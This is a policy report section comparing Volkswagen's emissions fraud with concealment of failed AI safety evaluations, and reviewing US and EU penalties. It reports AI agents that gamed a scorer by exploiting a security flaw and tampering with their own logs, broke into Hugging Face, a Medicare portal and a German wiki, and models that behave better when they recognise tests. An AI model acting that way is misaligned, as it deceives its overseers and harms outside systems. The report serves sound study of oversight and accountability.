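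### Why the findings conflict

Prosecutors who handle cartels believe prison deters offenders, while the reviews find that punishment has little effect. One reason for the difference is that courts rarely imprison anyone for most corporate offences, and a study cannot measure the effect of a threat that hardly changes. Simpson and colleagues found only two usable results that tracked punishment and individual offending over time. American cartel cases are unusual because they regularly lead to prison. Courts imprisoned 149 people between July 1999 and late 2011, including 47 foreigners.

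Undetected offences distort the results as well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that tougher enforcement cuts the true number of offences from 100 to 60 but doubles the share that investigators discover from 20 to 40 per cent. Recorded offences rise:

$$100 \times 0.2 = 20 \quad \text{but} \quad 60 \times 0.4 = 24$$

A researcher using official records would wrongly conclude that enforcement had failed. Such records could also lead a researcher to conclude wrongly that enforcement had worked, because a shortage of known repeat offenders could mean either that convicted companies became honest or that they became better at hiding their offences.

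Asking managers directly avoids this problem, but what they say they would do may differ from what they do. Simpson and colleagues found that studies based on people's own reports generally showed more deterrence than studies based on official records. This is probably partly because the records miss some deterrence and partly because people exaggerate how law-abiding they are.

### The closest match to Volkswagen

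The Volkswagen record best fits the reviews' finding that combined measures work better than punishment alone. The road test made European diesels cleaner at a time when fines and prison sentences were also in the news. But the sentences did not stop the cheating at Hino and Daihatsu, which the test did not cover.

The evidence from cartels gives more support to the idea that prison deters, but price-fixers face a very different threat. American prosecutors charged 30 people over cartels in the 2005 fiscal year, and 11 of them were owners, chief executives or presidents. The two people imprisoned over the Volkswagen fraud were much more junior. Most of the foreign price-fixers were sentenced to less than a year, far less than Schmidt, so the number and rank of the people imprisoned may matter more than the length of their sentences.

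Volkswagen's employees also had much less to gain by confessing than cartel members do. Thorsten D. confessed and was still convicted, and Liang went to prison despite cooperating. In a cartel case, the first to come forward could have escaped prosecution. A cartel also depends on people at rival companies, who have strong reasons to betray one another, while everyone in Volkswagen's engine department worked for the same employer. Prison would be more likely to deter a fraud like Volkswagen's if an engineer who objected, as some did in 2006, could count on immunity for reporting it.

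## What concealing a failed AI safety evaluation would involve

An AI developer that hid a failed safety test could mislead governments and the public much as Volkswagen misled its regulators. But carmakers had to meet a legal limit on an official test, whereas AI developers largely choose their own tests and decide what counts as failing. This makes it harder to say when a developer has committed an equivalent fraud.

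### How developers test their models

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI model has dangerous abilities or behaves dangerously. It might measure how well the model breaks into computers, or check whether the model deceives its users. Many evaluations involve agents, which are AI models that use tools such as a web browser to carry out multi-step tasks. In ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity problems, an agent has to solve each problem and produce a piece of text called a flag. An automated scorer then checks whether the agent obtained the flag legitimately.

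Developers run most of these tests themselves. They usually publish the results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model, and some also write risk reports on how dangerous their models could be. Independent evaluators also test developers' models or check the developers' own tests. One of the best known is METR, a non-profit that has run trial risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four of those companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning.

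A developer's managers rely on test results to decide whether to release a model. Governments, customers and companies that an AI agent might attack rely on what the developer publishes. Evaluators also rely on the developer for information. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined the part of an Anthropic risk report about models automating research and development. The evidence for the review included five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. An evaluator in that position can spot inconsistencies but may miss a careful lie. American regulators had the same weakness when they trusted carmakers to describe their own software.

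### The elements of concealment

Concealment means knowingly hiding a test result from someone entitled to rely on it, or misstating it to them. The table splits that definition into five elements and matches each to the Volkswagen case.

| Element | At Volkswagen | At an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| A result | The cars met the NOx limit in test mode but not on the road | A test shows that a model can do, or does, something dangerous |
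| Knowledge | Engineers explained the software to two supervisors in July 2012 | Someone responsible for what the company tells others knows the result |
| A duty or a representation | Applications had to list and justify such software | A law, a contract or the developer's own published claim covers the result |
| A false or missing statement | In October 2014 employees blamed driving patterns and technical issues | The developer misstates the result or leaves it out |
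| Reliance | CARB approved the 2016 three-litre cars a day after Audi's false assurance | A regulator, evaluator or customer is entitled to act on the statement |

The most likely disputes are over what a developer knew and what it had a duty to disclose. A record of dangerous behaviour can go unread in a company's logs for months, which is poor monitoring but not concealment until somebody responsible finds it. A developer doesn't have to publish everything it knows, but if it announces that a model passed its safety tests, it can't leave out one that the model failed.

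Reliance does not require the deception to succeed. Volkswagen's employees were concealing the device when they lied to CARB in October 2014, even though CARB kept asking questions afterward.

An evaluation can reasonably count as "failed" if its result crosses a limit that the developer or a regulator set beforehand, or if the result would probably have changed the recipient's decision.

### Six cases, from clear to doubtful

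In the easiest case, a regulator asks whether a model failed a test, and an employee who knows that it did says no. Volkswagen and Hino both lied to regulators in this way. AI developers already face official questions. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The subpoena concerned an incident that July in which agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. A subpoena demands evidence and does not imply that OpenAI has hidden any.

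A developer could give an evaluator a safe version of a model and release a more dangerous one under the same name. The test results would then be a poor guide to the released model, just as laboratory tests of Volkswagens in their clean mode were a poor guide to their emissions on the road. But developers often change a model between testing and release, and they sometimes test it without its usual safeguards to see the worst it can do. Neither practice is concealment if the developer explains the difference, but either becomes concealment if the developer knows the difference matters and lets people believe the two versions are the same.

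**Omitting a failed test.** How serious this is depends on what the developer claimed. Leaving a test out of a system card that describes itself as a selection is less serious than leaving it out of a list of every test. A developer may also have a good reason to discard a result, such as a faulty scorer. In the July incident, OpenAI's agents found a way to produce ExploitGym flags without solving the problems as intended. OpenAI could fairly have discarded those scores as a measure of hacking skill, but if it had also kept quiet about how the agents got them, it would have hidden the more important finding.

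**Reporting the best of many runs.** Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model switches off its monitoring in 5 per cent of attempts. It passes the test if it never does so in 20 attempts, which will happen with a probability of

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

A developer that runs the whole test five times has a much better chance of getting at least one pass:

$$1 - (1 - 0.36)^5 \approx 0.89$$

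If a developer runs a safety evaluation several times and publishes only the pass, presenting it as the typical result, it has concealed the failures. In a test of dangerous abilities, however, publishing the model's highest score is the cautious choice, because it shows the most the model could do. Selective publication is concealment when the developer picks the run that looked safest and hides the fact that there were others.

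Reporting an incident late hides it only temporarily, but a victim may need the information during that time. The delay is concealment if the developer knew what had happened, had a duty to report it sooner, and delayed the report to keep its recipient from finding out. Without that intention, the delay might still breach a reporting rule, but it would not be the same wrong as Volkswagen's.

**Redacting an outside report.** Redaction is the least clear case of concealment because readers usually know that something is missing. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites commercial sensitivity and the risk of helping malicious actors as reasons for withholding information. METR states whether the redacted material was important to its conclusions. A redaction would be concealment if the remaining text gave a false impression and the company stopped the evaluator from correcting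 it.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how small the difference between a public and a private account can be. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what the company told the public about how much AI was accelerating its research with what it told METR privately. Publicly, Anthropic described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2". Privately, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that the figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

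Anthropic's public wording matched its central estimate but left out much of the uncertainty. Anthropic also gave the fuller version to an evaluator who was free to criticise the difference and did so. This was very different from what Volkswagen did, but a reader who saw only the public version would have been more confident than Anthropic was.

### Models that behave differently in tests

An AI model may behave better when its surroundings look like a test. Volkswagen's engineers designed the defeat device to make cars behave well only under test conditions, but a model can develop similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it. It learns from a vast amount of text, some of it about AI tests, and developers then reward it for behaviour that a grader scores highly. If a test looks artificial, the model may respond in the way that earned high scores in training.

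In system cards from 2025 and 2026, developers acknowledged that models sometimes write in their reasoning that they seem to be in a test, which makes a good result harder to interpret. Developers call this evaluation awareness. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, lists it among the main limits of testing a finished model. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), its joint research with OpenAI also found that, as training goes on, models can increasingly favour what a grader prefers over what users ask for.

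OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident gives an example of training that accidentally rewards cheating. An agent that was supposed to recreate a program instead exploited a security flaw to reach the original, copied the answer and was rewarded for completing the task, Axios reported. The agents that attacked Hugging Face went further and tampered with the logs of their own actions to fool the scorer. This looks a little like Volkswagen's employees deleting files, but the employees were protecting their company from outsiders, whereas the agents were misleading the company testing them.

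A developer that knows about such a gap could still use it to mislead others. In another invented example, a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of the tests it recognises and 10 per cent of those it does not. If it recognises 80 per cent of them, the average is

$$0.8 \times 1\% + 0.2 \times 10\% = 2.8\%$$

In ordinary use, where nothing resembles a test, the model would misbehave 10 per cent of the time, more than three and a half times the 2.8 per cent rate found in the evaluation. A developer that has measured this gap and publishes 2.8 per cent as a guide to ordinary use is concealing a result. It is not concealing anything if it publishes the figure with a clear warning about the gap, or if it does not know the gap exists.

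The difficult case is a developer that suspects a gap and decides not to measure it. On a strict reading, it can't conceal a result it doesn't know. That reading would reward the developer for not looking, much as Arlen and Kraakman feared that large fines reward firms for not monitoring their staff. When American prosecutors calculated Volkswagen's fine, they counted wilful ignorance by senior people against the company. The same approach seems right for an AI developer that declines to run an easy and obvious check because it expects a bad result.

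A developer would come closest to building a defeat device if it found that training was teaching a model to recognize tests and continued because the model's scores were improving. Volkswagen's supervisors made a similar choice after July 2012, when they learned what the software did and let engineers make it better at detecting tests.

### Delays and disclosures in 2026

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports, citing documents tabled in the Australian parliament, that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs, and that OpenAI told the agency responsible for Medicare on 10 September, 83 days after the breach.

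The documents do not show that anyone at OpenAI knew during the first 54 of those days. The remaining 29 are harder to excuse, because the security team had a written record by then. OpenAI may have been checking what the agent had done, but it could have sent a short warning in the meantime. It sent the news to an inbox meant for security tips from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email, so the Australian government caused part of the delay. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

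The Medicare case meets the test of a result and, from August, the test of knowledge. Whether OpenAI had a duty to report sooner is a legal question. The email described how the model had got in, reported no evidence that it had seen patients' records, and offered supporting evidence. Nothing in it resembles the false explanations that Volkswagen gave CARB. The public record shows late reporting but no sign of deceit.

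OpenAI's silence over another incident is more troubling. According to Nolan (2026), a swarm of its agents hijacked a German wiki site earlier in the year, and the company confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks. Not announcing a known incident is concealment only if somebody was entitled to be told. The site's operators obviously were, but it is less clear that the public was.

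By contrast, OpenAI promptly disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in. Hugging Face reported the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents had done it, and said so publicly the next day, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Volkswagen took about sixteen months to admit what its employees already knew. OpenAI also published a 37-page report conceding that it could have responded sooner based on early signals, and asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, to write their own analysis.

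OpenAI was under some pressure to disclose the incident, because the victim was already investigating and might have traced the attack. Forlini also noted that OpenAI left out the instructions it had given the agents, which would help outsiders judge how far the company had prompted the behaviour. But a company determined to hide the incident would hardly have given outside researchers about 1,300 transcripts. Anthropic took a similar risk when it gave METR its unredacted risk report.

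### The dismissals at OpenAI

Less than three months after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager. The three and the company disagree about why they were dismissed.

OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not publish the details. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports the researchers' accounts. Korbak said the company told him he was fired for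 how he had communicated with METR, which was his job. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said she had been given that access for recruiting and had asked the company to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni believes the three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. In a joint letter, they denied leaking to the press and warned that the dismissals were discouraging others from speaking.

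Neither account identifies a failed test that OpenAI hid, so the dispute is not itself a case of concealment. OpenAI may have had good grounds, since confidentiality matters to evaluators too. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy, with code names for the most sensitive projects. An employee who mishandled such information could damage the trust that outside testing depends on.

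But the dismissals could make future concealment easier even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct. Colleagues cannot see which rule the three broke, so they don't know how much they can safely tell an evaluator, and the cautious response is to say less. The first Volkswagen employee to tell American regulators the truth had to depart from an approved script. Before doing the same, an engineer at an AI company might reasonably want to know what would happen to them.

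The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end METR's work or restrict outside auditors. OpenAI did not end the work. In November, METR was one of four evaluators to sign an agreement with the company, although OpenAI offered narrower access than it had promised.

### Testing with and without permission

The West Virginia team could test Volkswagen's cars without the company's permission because it could rent or borrow them. Outsiders can test a released AI model in roughly the same way, by paying to use it. They cannot do this with a model still in training, and its developer controls the internal records and monitoring systems. Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

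| Evaluator | What it could examine | The company's control |
|---|---|---|
| West Virginia University, 2014 | Three diesel cars on public roads | None |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer 2026 | Agent transcripts, mostly from 7 to 13 July, and staff, over six days on site | OpenAI set the period and supplied the data |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Anthropic's systems and information, with access like an employee's | Narrow redactions, but no veto over conclusions |
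| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Whether models undermine efforts to control them, over four months | Limited access, but Apollo may publicly explain the limits |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from November 2026 | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour, over six weeks | Agreed scope, with possible redactions and delays |

The six days come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), and the six weeks from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that METR would place six people at Anthropic and that Anthropic could not veto what they published. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lets evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential material and ask for delays.

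Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the programme that followed as apparently much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that it fell short of the promise but credited the company with voluntarily choosing credible evaluators.

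An evaluator that depends on a company's invitation has a reason to be lenient. METR is funded by donations but relies on AI companies for access and computing credits. It still criticised Anthropic's public wording, so this reliance does not always prevent criticism. A more basic problem is that a company with something to hide can decline to invite any evaluator, which Volkswagen could not do.

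The West Virginia researchers could measure the NOx in their road test but could only guess at the cause. METR and Redwood had inside access, so they could read the agents' reasoning and learn why they carried out the Hugging Face attack. They found that the agents could already produce answers to the test and had attacked mainly to learn how to trick the scorer. Most reports had assumed that the agents were looking for the answers.

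### Where the parallel breaks down

The law set a fixed NOx limit for Volkswagen's cars, so it was clear what counted as failing. AI developers have no agreed limit for how well a model may hack or how often it may deceive. Many set their own thresholds, which they can also change. Volkswagen's cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit, which left little room for an innocent explanation, whereas a dispute over the difference between 1.97 and 2 would leave plenty.

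AI safety measurements are also easier to dispute than emissions readings. Two competent laboratories should get similar readings from the same car, but a model's score can change with its instructions, its tools and the amount of reasoning it is allowed. OpenAI allowed some agents in the ExploitGym tests far more reasoning than its customers get. A developer could argue, honestly or not, that such a result exaggerates what the released model would do. Investigators would often need internal messages to tell whether the argument was honest, as they did at Volkswagen.

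The harm may also come later or never happen. Volkswagen's cars were already polluting the air, so researchers could estimate the harm from each month of lying. A failed test for dangerous abilities is a warning about what somebody might do with the model, or what the model might do unprompted. If no disaster follows, the developer can claim that the test was wrong, even though good warnings often concern events that are unlikely in any given year. Concealment is therefore better judged by what the developer knew and said at the time than by what happened afterwards.

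## What penalties AI developers and their executives face for concealment

An executive who hides a failed AI safety test can go to prison in the United States, but only under general laws against fraud and obstruction. The laws written specifically for AI developers punish the company, not its managers. California's maximum fine is less than a leading developer's revenue in half an hour.

### Laws written for AI developers

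California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) describes it as the first American law on the safety of the most advanced AI. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and may not lie about following it. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

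A large developer that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue to collect it. Smaller developers must not lie about catastrophic risk either, but the penalty does not apply to them.

The law also does not cover many results that a developer might want to hide. A company could conceal that its model often deceives ordinary users, unless the result was relevant to a catastrophic risk or to a test the company had promised in its own framework. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, but the term mostly covers incidents that have already caused death, injury or catastrophic damage. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach at least 29 days after its security team recorded it, but a theft of data alone would probably not count as a critical safety incident.

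The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, bans the same false statements, with a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Developers have only 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they know enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. That makes it harder to delay reporting by leaving an investigation unfinished. Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026 with the same maximum penalties, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

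Legislators in California and New York had considered much larger fines. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee records that amendments to SB 53 lowered the maximum fine from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York cut its penalties from $10 million and $30 million.

The EU can fine developers far more. Under Article 101 of its AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fines cover intentional or negligent breaches, including giving the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information when it requests it. The Commission has had this power since 2 August 2026, but providers have until August 2027 to bring models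 that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

Congress has not yet overridden the state laws, but several members want to. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would stop states from regulating how developers report and audit catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as the bill's targets. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no action since the House sent the bill to committee on 23 July. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were drafting another bill that would override state AI laws.

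*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would increase the fine but narrow the ban. It would prohibit a developer from "knowingly" making an inaccurate statement or giving a false impression in the report it publishes with a new model. California's ban does not require knowledge and covers statements made anywhere. Under the federal rule, each day a violation continued would count as a new violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million.

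| Law | Status in December 2026 | Who pays | Maximum for a false statement | Can it punish an employee? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Large developers | $1 million | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | Large developers | $1 million, then $3 million | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Mostly starts January 2027 | Large developers | $1 million, then $3 million | No |
| EU AI Act | Fines since August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models | 3% of turnover or €15 million | No |
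| FRONTIER Act | Bill in committee | Developers of frontier models | $1 million a day | Not for a false statement |

The FRONTIER Act would make it a crime to wilfully disobey an order from the Secretary of Commerce to stop training or using a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. PRIA, a service that tracks legislation, puts the maximum sentence at ten years in prison. The order would bind anyone who knew of it and helped the developer break it, so an executive could face prosecution. But the offence would not cover lying about the test that should have prompted the order.

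### General fraud law

American prosecutors also used general criminal law against Volkswagen's staff. The table lists the federal offences that would most closely fit concealing an AI safety test.

| Offence | Maximum prison term | What an AI executive would have to do | Closest Volkswagen parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | 5 years | Knowingly lie to the federal government about something that matters to its work | Schmidt's Clean Air Act count |
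| Conspiracy | 5 years | Agree with others to commit a federal crime or to obstruct a federal agency by deceit | Liang's and Schmidt's main charge |
| Wire fraud | 20 years | Use false safety claims to get money from customers or investors | Three of the untested charges against Winterkorn |
| Destroying records | 20 years | Delete logs or messages to impede a federal investigation | Volkswagen's obstruction plea |
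| Securities fraud | 20 or 25 years, depending on the statute | Deceive investors about a result that would affect the value of their shares | German charges against Diess and Pötsch, which ended without a verdict |
| False certification of a financial report | 10 years, or 20 if wilful | Sign a report while knowing that it breaks the rules | None |

Conspiracy is the charge that best matches the Volkswagen cases. It does not require anyone to lose money if the aim was to obstruct a federal agency. Volkswagen could not sell a car without a federal certificate, so its staff had to deceive a federal agency, but an AI developer needs no federal licence to release a model. Its staff commit a federal crime if the developer volunteers for government testing and lies about the results, but they may not be committing one if it avoids testing and says nothing.

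Lying to a state agency or an independent evaluator such as METR is not in itself a federal false statement. Prosecutors could try wire fraud, but they would have to show that the lie was meant to obtain money or property. In *Cleveland v. United States* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a state licence is not property while the state still holds it, so deceiving a regulator to get one does not meet that requirement. Executives face more legal risk when they deceive customers. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the court held that a lie which persuades someone to sign a contract can be fraud even if the liar did not intend to cause a financial loss. An executive who sold a model to a hospital by hiding a test it had failed might therefore be guilty of fraud even if the model worked well.

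The chief executive and finance chief of a publicly traded company must also personally certify each quarterly and annual report. Those of Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, already do, and any AI developer that goes public will have to. But the certificate mainly concerns the company's finances. A failed safety test would matter only if it threatened the business so much, for example by putting a major product launch in doubt, that omitting it would make the report misleading.

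### When concealment stops paying

Suppose a developer finds that its next model failed a safety test, and fixing the problem would delay the release by a month. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in January 2026 that the company's annualised revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025. If the developer earned revenue at that rate, it would take in about $55 million a day, and California's maximum fine for one violation would equal about 26 minutes of sales.

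The company would not lose a whole month's revenue, because its older models would stay on sale. The example assumes that the new model would raise revenue by 10 per cent from its first day and that half the extra revenue would be profit. A 30-day delay would then cost

$$55 \times 30 \times 0.10 \times 0.5 \approx \$82 \text{ million}$$

The expected-penalty formula also assumes that the company tells one lie, values every dollar equally, always pays the maximum fine if caught, and suffers no other loss. Under these assumptions, concealment is unprofitable on average when the chance of detection exceeds $82 million divided by the fine.

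| Penalty | Fine | Chance of detection needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | Even certainty is not enough |
| New York, repeat violation | $3 million | Even certainty is not enough |
| FRONTIER Act, lie uncorrected for a year | $365 million | 22% |
| US fraud conviction, fine of twice the gain | $164 million | 50% |
| EU AI Act, 3% of $20 billion | $600 million | 14% |

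California's fine would be too small to deter lying even if every lie were detected. The state would have to prove at least 83 separate violations, and collect the maximum for each, before lying cost more than honesty. The fourth row uses the federal rule behind Volkswagen's criminal fine, which allows up to twice the gain or loss. If a court counts only the gain, the chance of detection must reach 50 per cent before the expected fine can match the gain, however large the fraud.

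The result for Europe depends heavily on the assumptions. If the new model raised revenue by 30 per cent instead of 10, the threshold would rise from 14 to 41 per cent. If the Commission imposed a tenth of the maximum fine, even certain detection would not be enough. The fine is also based on the previous year's turnover, so the threshold would be about 27 per cent for a company whose revenue had since doubled to $20 billion.

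Losing customers could cost the developer more than any fine in the table that existing American law allows. If exposure cost it 2 per cent of a year's revenue, at the same profit margin, it would lose $200 million in profit. Together with California's $1 million fine, that would make concealment unprofitable if the chance of detection were above 41 per cent. Almost all the deterrence would then come from customers, but Volkswagen's return to the top of the European market suggests that customers can forgive a company after a fraud is exposed.

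Suppose the head of a safety team would gain $2 million in shares from an on-time release and would pay $20 million to avoid prison and the end of a career. A 10 per cent chance of conviction would deter this person. If prosecutors convict one guilty executive for every four companies they catch, the company's chance of being caught has to be 40 per cent to produce that risk. The state AI laws provide no court penalties for executives.

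### Proposals to punish executives

An early draft of SB 1047, a California bill, came closer than any other proposal to making individuals liable for false safety results. The April 2024 version, in the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), would have required developers of the most powerful models to certify each year that they were following the law. The chief technology officer or someone more senior would have had to sign the certification under penalty of perjury.

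The start-up investor Y Combinator objected that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee how others would misuse their software. The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that perjury requires a deliberate lie. Wiener was right about the law, but he replaced the criminal penalty with a civil one in August 2024, and the governor vetoed the bill anyway.

More recent proposals mostly concern other conduct, and neither of the two bills described here is aimed at executives who lie about a test. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported that a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. Tom's Hardware, in *Bernie Sanders proposes 20 year prison sentence for AI devs*, reported that Senator Bernie Sanders proposed 20 years in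 prison for developers who keep working on superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. The same bill would create a federal department to police the industry, Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

In October, Sanders (2026) also called on prosecutors to charge chief executives "when their products break the law". Such a charge would be easier to prove than concealment, because prosecutors would not have to show what the executive knew. But an executive who published a dangerous result could then be punished for the same incident as one who hid it, which would weaken the reason to publish.

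### Whether the threat of prison discourages honesty

The main objection to criminal penalties is that frightened staff will run fewer tests, write less down and report nothing. Arlen and Kraakman made a similar argument about fines on companies that monitor their employees, as did Hamdani and Klement.

The deletions at Volkswagen support part of the objection. Fear evidently led employees to destroy evidence once an investigation was close, though they may have feared dismissal as much as prison. But that fear came too late to explain most of the secrecy. Supervisors had already told engineers to destroy a document about the software in July 2012, when no regulator was asking questions. Volkswagen's German staff also weren't candid, even though Germany had no law against lying to regulators.

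Destroying the evidence only partly worked, because investigators recovered many of the files. AI developers hold much larger records, including transcripts of what their agents did, but they can decide how long to keep them. California requires developers to keep for five years anything they redact from a published safety document. It does not require them to keep the results of every test, so a developer could routinely delete failed runs long before anyone asked for them.

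A law that punished only deliberate lies would not punish anyone for running a test and honestly reporting a bad result. But it would still give a manager a reason not to run the test, since nobody can lie about a result that does not exist. The law would therefore have to require particular tests as well as honest reporting. SB 53 largely leaves the choice of tests to the developer, which writes its own framework and sets its own thresholds.

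The objection is strongest for someone who has already lied. The hypothetical manager described earlier kept quiet because the expected punishment for silence was €2.4 million, less than the €3 million for confessing. If he had immunity like that in American cartel cases, confessing might cost him only €1 million in lost career prospects, leaving him €1.4 million better off than if he kept quiet.

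Immunity might work less well inside one AI company than among rival price-fixers, because colleagues have less reason to betray one another. But several people usually know about an important test, and each would worry that another might confess first. Immunity would also have to be automatic. Otherwise, anyone who knew what happened to Thorsten D. might stay silent.

Existing AI laws protect people who report wrongdoing but do not offer immunity to those who took part in it. SB 53 bars developers from punishing staff responsible for managing critical safety risks for reporting a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Once an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the developer has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. SB 53 does not protect reports to independent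 evaluators, so an employee in Korbak's position could not rely on it when telling METR about a problem, although California's general whistleblower law might help in some cases.

### Designing a better penalty

The Volkswagen record supports four features of a law against concealment, with different degrees of confidence.

Outside testing should come first, because a penalty for hiding a result matters little if nobody can find the result. Outside testers exposed Volkswagen with three cars and a $69,000 budget, and European diesels became clean when regulators made manufacturers pass a test on the road. The comparison is imperfect because outsiders cannot rent an unreleased AI model as they can a car. From 2028 Illinois will require an annual independent audit, but the auditor will check whether the developer followed its own framework, which may be undemanding. The FRONTIER Act would go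 further for developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending. They would have to give a licensed evaluator access to unredacted records, and the government could order a new assessment to reproduce earlier findings. But the developer would still hire the evaluator, which would be immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe it had failed to foresee.

A named executive should certify the results. At Volkswagen, so many engineers and supervisors knew something about the software that courts are still working out who knew what, and Winterkorn denies having understood the problem. A signature would make it harder for an executive to blame subordinates, especially if the executive also had the power to delay the release. Under the FRONTIER Act, the evaluator instead certifies that its report is accurate and complete, so the person who could hide a result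 from the evaluator does not have to sign anything. The Volkswagen case does not directly test certification, though. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the executive knew the statement was false, and staff might prepare paperwork to protect the boss, as they did in South Korea.

The company should not be able to pay for the individual's punishment. Volkswagen paid the €9 million that ended the case against Diess and Pötsch, and insurers covered most of what the company recovered over its former directors' conduct. Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, lets a company reimburse a manager's criminal fine only if the manager acted in good faith and had no reason to think the conduct was illegal. Such a rule can fail to stop payments that end a case without a finding of guilt, as happened with the German payment. The evidence that making individuals bear their own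 punishment deters is also weak. In the Exeter experiment, fines on managers worked no better than fines on firms, so the main advantage of punishing individuals may come from prison, which nobody else can serve for them.

Finally, cases should move quickly. American courts sentenced Liang and Schmidt within about two years of the scandal. The first German sentences took nearly eight years, and Winterkorn became too ill to stand trial. In eight years, an AI developer could release several generations of models, and its managers could move to other companies. But researchers know little about how speed affects deterrence, and the American cases were quick partly because both men pleaded guilty. Prosecutors who hurry may also pursue only the people they can reach most easily, who in Detroit were an engineer and a mid-level manager.
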